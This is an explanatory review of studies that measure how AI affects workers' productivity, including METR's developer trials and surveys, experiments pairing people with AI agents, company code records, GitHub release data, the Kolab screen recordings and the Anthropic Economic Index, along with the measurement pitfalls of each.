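This example assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. They may not, since developers in the original trial were wrong about AI's average effect, although they may still have known which tasks it helped with more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its raw estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

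Another problem was that one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the work was not quite the same in both. Developers who did something else while an agent ran in the background found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

METR is therefore considering other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but would cover less of their normal work. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but they would no longer choose their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and small effects would be harder to detect.

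As AI becomes more useful, people give up more by working without it, so a fair comparison is harder to run. Measuring collaboration can therefore get harder even when people still have plenty to contribute.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, what they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question.

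The speedup on a task can differ from the increase in the value of a person's work, because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster to do. Suppose a sales manager uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She is ten times as fast at this task, but she would never have spent ten hours on it. The chart is worth only as much to her as two hours of her usual work, so AI has doubled the value of that hour.

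The same problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR had a model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The apparent time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI similarly warns that its estimates from code changes may include code that would have been too expensive to write without AI.

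The survey answers may also be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

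### A colleague or an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared people working with an AI agent to people working with each other. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, much as a human partner could, but it could not submit the ads. The experiment took place in October 2024, so the agent was much weaker than current ones.

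People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more ads per worker. Raters scored their text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images slightly lower. The ads were also more alike, which someone judging each ad separately would not notice. A company that wants ten different ideas for a campaign might care more about variety than about a small improvement in the average text.

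Ju and Aral produced the ads in a laboratory-style experiment but tested them realistically, running about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team had nearly the same click rate. The results are consistent with a click rate anywhere from about 6 percent lower to 4 percent higher with an AI partner, so a large difference is unlikely. Better text was associated with more clicks, but the gain in text quality was too small to make a clear difference overall.

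The 50 percent figure is easy to misread because it measures output per worker, and a human team has two workers. If two people make eight ads together, they make four each. A person with an AI partner would make six, which is 50 percent more per worker but two fewer ads than the human team makes.

Ju and Aral point out that they did not test anyone working alone, so they can't calculate uplift. AI helped individuals in earlier studies, which makes it more likely that it helped here too, but those studies can't establish by how much. The experiment is most useful to an employer deciding whether to pair an employee with another person or with an AI agent.

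### When a company doubles its code

Researchers can also follow people as they adopt AI in their ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

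The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises from 20 to 30 when they adopt AI, while those coworkers' output rises from 20 to 24, AI is estimated to have multiplied the developer's output by (30/20) / (24/20) = 1.25.

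The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. This estimate relies partly on an association between heavier AI use and higher output, but causation could run in both directions, since productive developers also have more occasions to use AI. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use.

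The developers did not seem to reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share of new features and bug fixes rose. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gain from AI was 44 percent in newer code repositories and an uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The 2025 METR trial used mature projects, so the age of the code, like the newer tools, might explain part of the difference between the two studies.

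Someone still had to review the extra code. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

Developers did not undo accepted changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sharp fall in quality. But they can only undo a faulty change if they notice the fault, and a reviewer who reads less carefully may miss faults that cause serious problems later. The company's target also counted every accepted change without subtracting the reviewers' time, so it did not measure the team's net gain.

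In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The problem extends beyond code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees produced more as they adopted new tools, but Anthropic sells those tools and uses them unusually heavily, so other companies may see smaller gains.

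### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened later in the process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared people who adopted AI tools with similar users from the same week a year earlier. They chose earlier users because many people who appeared not to use AI in the current year may have been using it privately.

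The table shows the estimated effect of using three successive kinds of tool together: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for others to use.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
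| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same developers can appear to be 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on the measure. Lines of code are the measure closest to the AI's output, but users benefit only when someone turns that code into working software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, and a value this low means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, the formula is

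Q = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code coming in, H is human effort and Q is the stage's output. Both start at 1, so Q is 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, Q rises to 1.21. If A rises tenfold, Q rises only to 1.26, and no further amount of code can push it much higher. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a huge increase in code can lead to a modest increase in finished software.

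The effect was even harder to find among users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose overall, although it changed little on SourceForge. Total use during applications' first three months did not rise on any of the four. The additional applications may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

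Even a count of releases can miss benefits, since one release may contain more improvements than another. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where a small tool may save many hours. People may also adopt an AI tool just as they begin an ambitious project. The study reduced this problem by choosing comparison users who were similarly active at the time, but it did not assign the tools at random.

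As researchers follow work closer to the people who use it, they can better judge whether it serves its purpose, but they find it harder to separate the effect of AI from other influences.

### Recordings of professionals with agents

Counts of output don't show what people did with an agent's suggestions. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI on problems from their own jobs. Each problem had to require professional judgement, involve at least five steps and lead to a finished product. Participants mainly used Claude but could also use other agents. They rated both the collaboration and the quality of the output from 1 to 5.

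The dataset, called Kolab, contains 115 hours of screen recordings from 100 sessions. Recordings show more than chat transcripts because much of the work happens outside the chat. In one session, an architect asked Claude for a floor plan, liked how it divided the space, and then rebuilt part of the layout in a design program, so the corrections didn't appear in the chat.

Hayati and colleagues divided each workflow into human and AI actions and calculated three measures. Burstiness describes the timing of a person's contact with the AI:

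B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between contacts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If a manager consults the AI every five minutes, σ is zero and B is −1. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 17 minutes, the average is still five minutes but B rises to about 0.16. People with burstier sessions tended to work alone for longer before first consulting the AI.

Workflow topology measures how often work branches into simultaneous activities, for example when someone edits a document while the agent searches for sources. It is the number of actions that lead to more than one next action, divided by the number of links between actions. Sessions with more branching had slightly lower satisfaction ratings (a correlation of −0.24). Switching between activities may have taken up people's time and attention, but people may also have started other work because the agent was slow or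 unhelpful.

AI retention is the share of the agent's outputs that people kept. Of 692 labelled outputs, people adopted 65.9 percent unchanged, modified 19.1 percent and rejected 15.0 percent. In legal work, they modified 41 percent. A high adoption rate could mean that the outputs were good or that people accepted them too readily.

The researchers then tested whether models could replace some of this human labelling. Each model watched a recording up to the end of the agent's output and predicted whether the person would adopt, modify or reject it. Always guessing "adopt" would be right about two thirds of the time, so the researchers used a score that gives the three responses equal weight. For each response,

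F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's predictions of that response that were correct, and R is the share of actual cases that the model found. The final score is the average for the three responses. Always guessing "adopt" scores 0.27, because it finds no modifications or rejections.

| Model | Predicting the person's response | Identifying it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "adopt" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
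| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-6 Astra was tested on only about half as many clips because of the cost, so its lead is uncertain. All three models did better than the simple guess, but even the best often failed to identify the person's response when the clip showed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, predicted that people would adopt 71 percent of the outputs they rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier workflow did not consistently help.

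The models also had trouble judging how satisfied people were. More than half of the professionals' ratings were 5, and no model had a smaller average error than always guessing 5, which was off by 0.682 points. That comparison somewhat understates the models' usefulness, because always guessing 5 can't identify any bad sessions, while GPT-6 Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the professionals'. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was only 0.08. A company that relied on such a model to find unhappy users would miss many of them.

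### What conversation logs can show

AI companies have records of far more work than researchers could film. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic says the reports show whether people augment their work by collaborating with Claude or automate it by delegating to Claude. A manager augments her work if she revises a summary with Claude over several messages, and automates it if she only asks for a finished summary.

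These classes describe how people interact with the AI, not how much they benefit. A long exchange might mean the manager has useful things to add, or that she had to correct the same mistake three times. A single request might save her an hour or produce a page she later throws away.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also used a model to sort the main output of each conversation into more than 30 types. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. It also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5.

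People delegated more in Claude Code, a tool for agents, than in ordinary chat or Cowork, by an average of 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference remained when both groups used a Sonnet model, so the product and its users seem to matter as well as the model. However, people choose which product to use, so this doesn't prove that switching products would change how someone works.

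Such patterns would be almost impossible to find in a trial with a few hundred people. Logs also show which tasks people choose to bring to a model, which could help benchmark builders select more realistic ones.

Records of real use are less useful for measuring success. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported five basic measures of use, including task complexity, autonomy and success, which it generated by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. Claude's estimated success rate fell as tasks became more complex, and the company roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

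A forecast of time saved can depend heavily on how often the AI succeeds. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with Claude, the apparent saving is 50 minutes. If Claude fails 40 percent of the time and the person then has to do the task by hand, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, and the saving falls to 26 minutes. This calculation assumes that the person notices every failure.

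The success rate also depends on which tasks people bring. Suppose 90 percent of requests are easy and 10 percent are hard, and a model succeeds on 95 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 87.5 percent. A better model succeeds on 98 percent of easy requests and 50 percent of hard ones, so users start to trust it with more difficult work. If half their requests are now hard, the overall rate falls to 74 percent, even though the model has improved on both kinds. Comparing similar tasks over time can reduce this problem, but people still tend to leave out tasks they expect the model to fail.

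The judge is a further source of error, because a model reading a conversation has to guess whether a user went silent because the answer worked or because they gave up. In Kolab, models struggled to judge satisfaction even from recordings of the work, and they found it harder to recognise when people had rejected an output if they had only the chat logs. Those error rates don't carry over directly to Anthropic's question about success, which differs from the questions in Kolab, but much the same information is missing.

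Anthropic acknowledges that it previously could not see Claude's effects outside user sessions. It now links usage to a survey, which had about 9,700 respondents in the June report. The people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their jobs. But the survey excludes infrequent users, and about 30 percent of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees. The survey also records what respondents believe about their work, and those beliefs may be as mistaken as the developers' estimates of their own speed.

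Researchers can study some later outcomes when an employer keeps its own records. He and colleagues could check whether developers undid a change because the company stored both its code history and its logs of AI use. The AI company's log of the sales manager's summary would probably end when she copied the text into a document. A researcher would need access to the document to learn whether she rewrote the opening, and would have to ask the board whether a director found a mistake.
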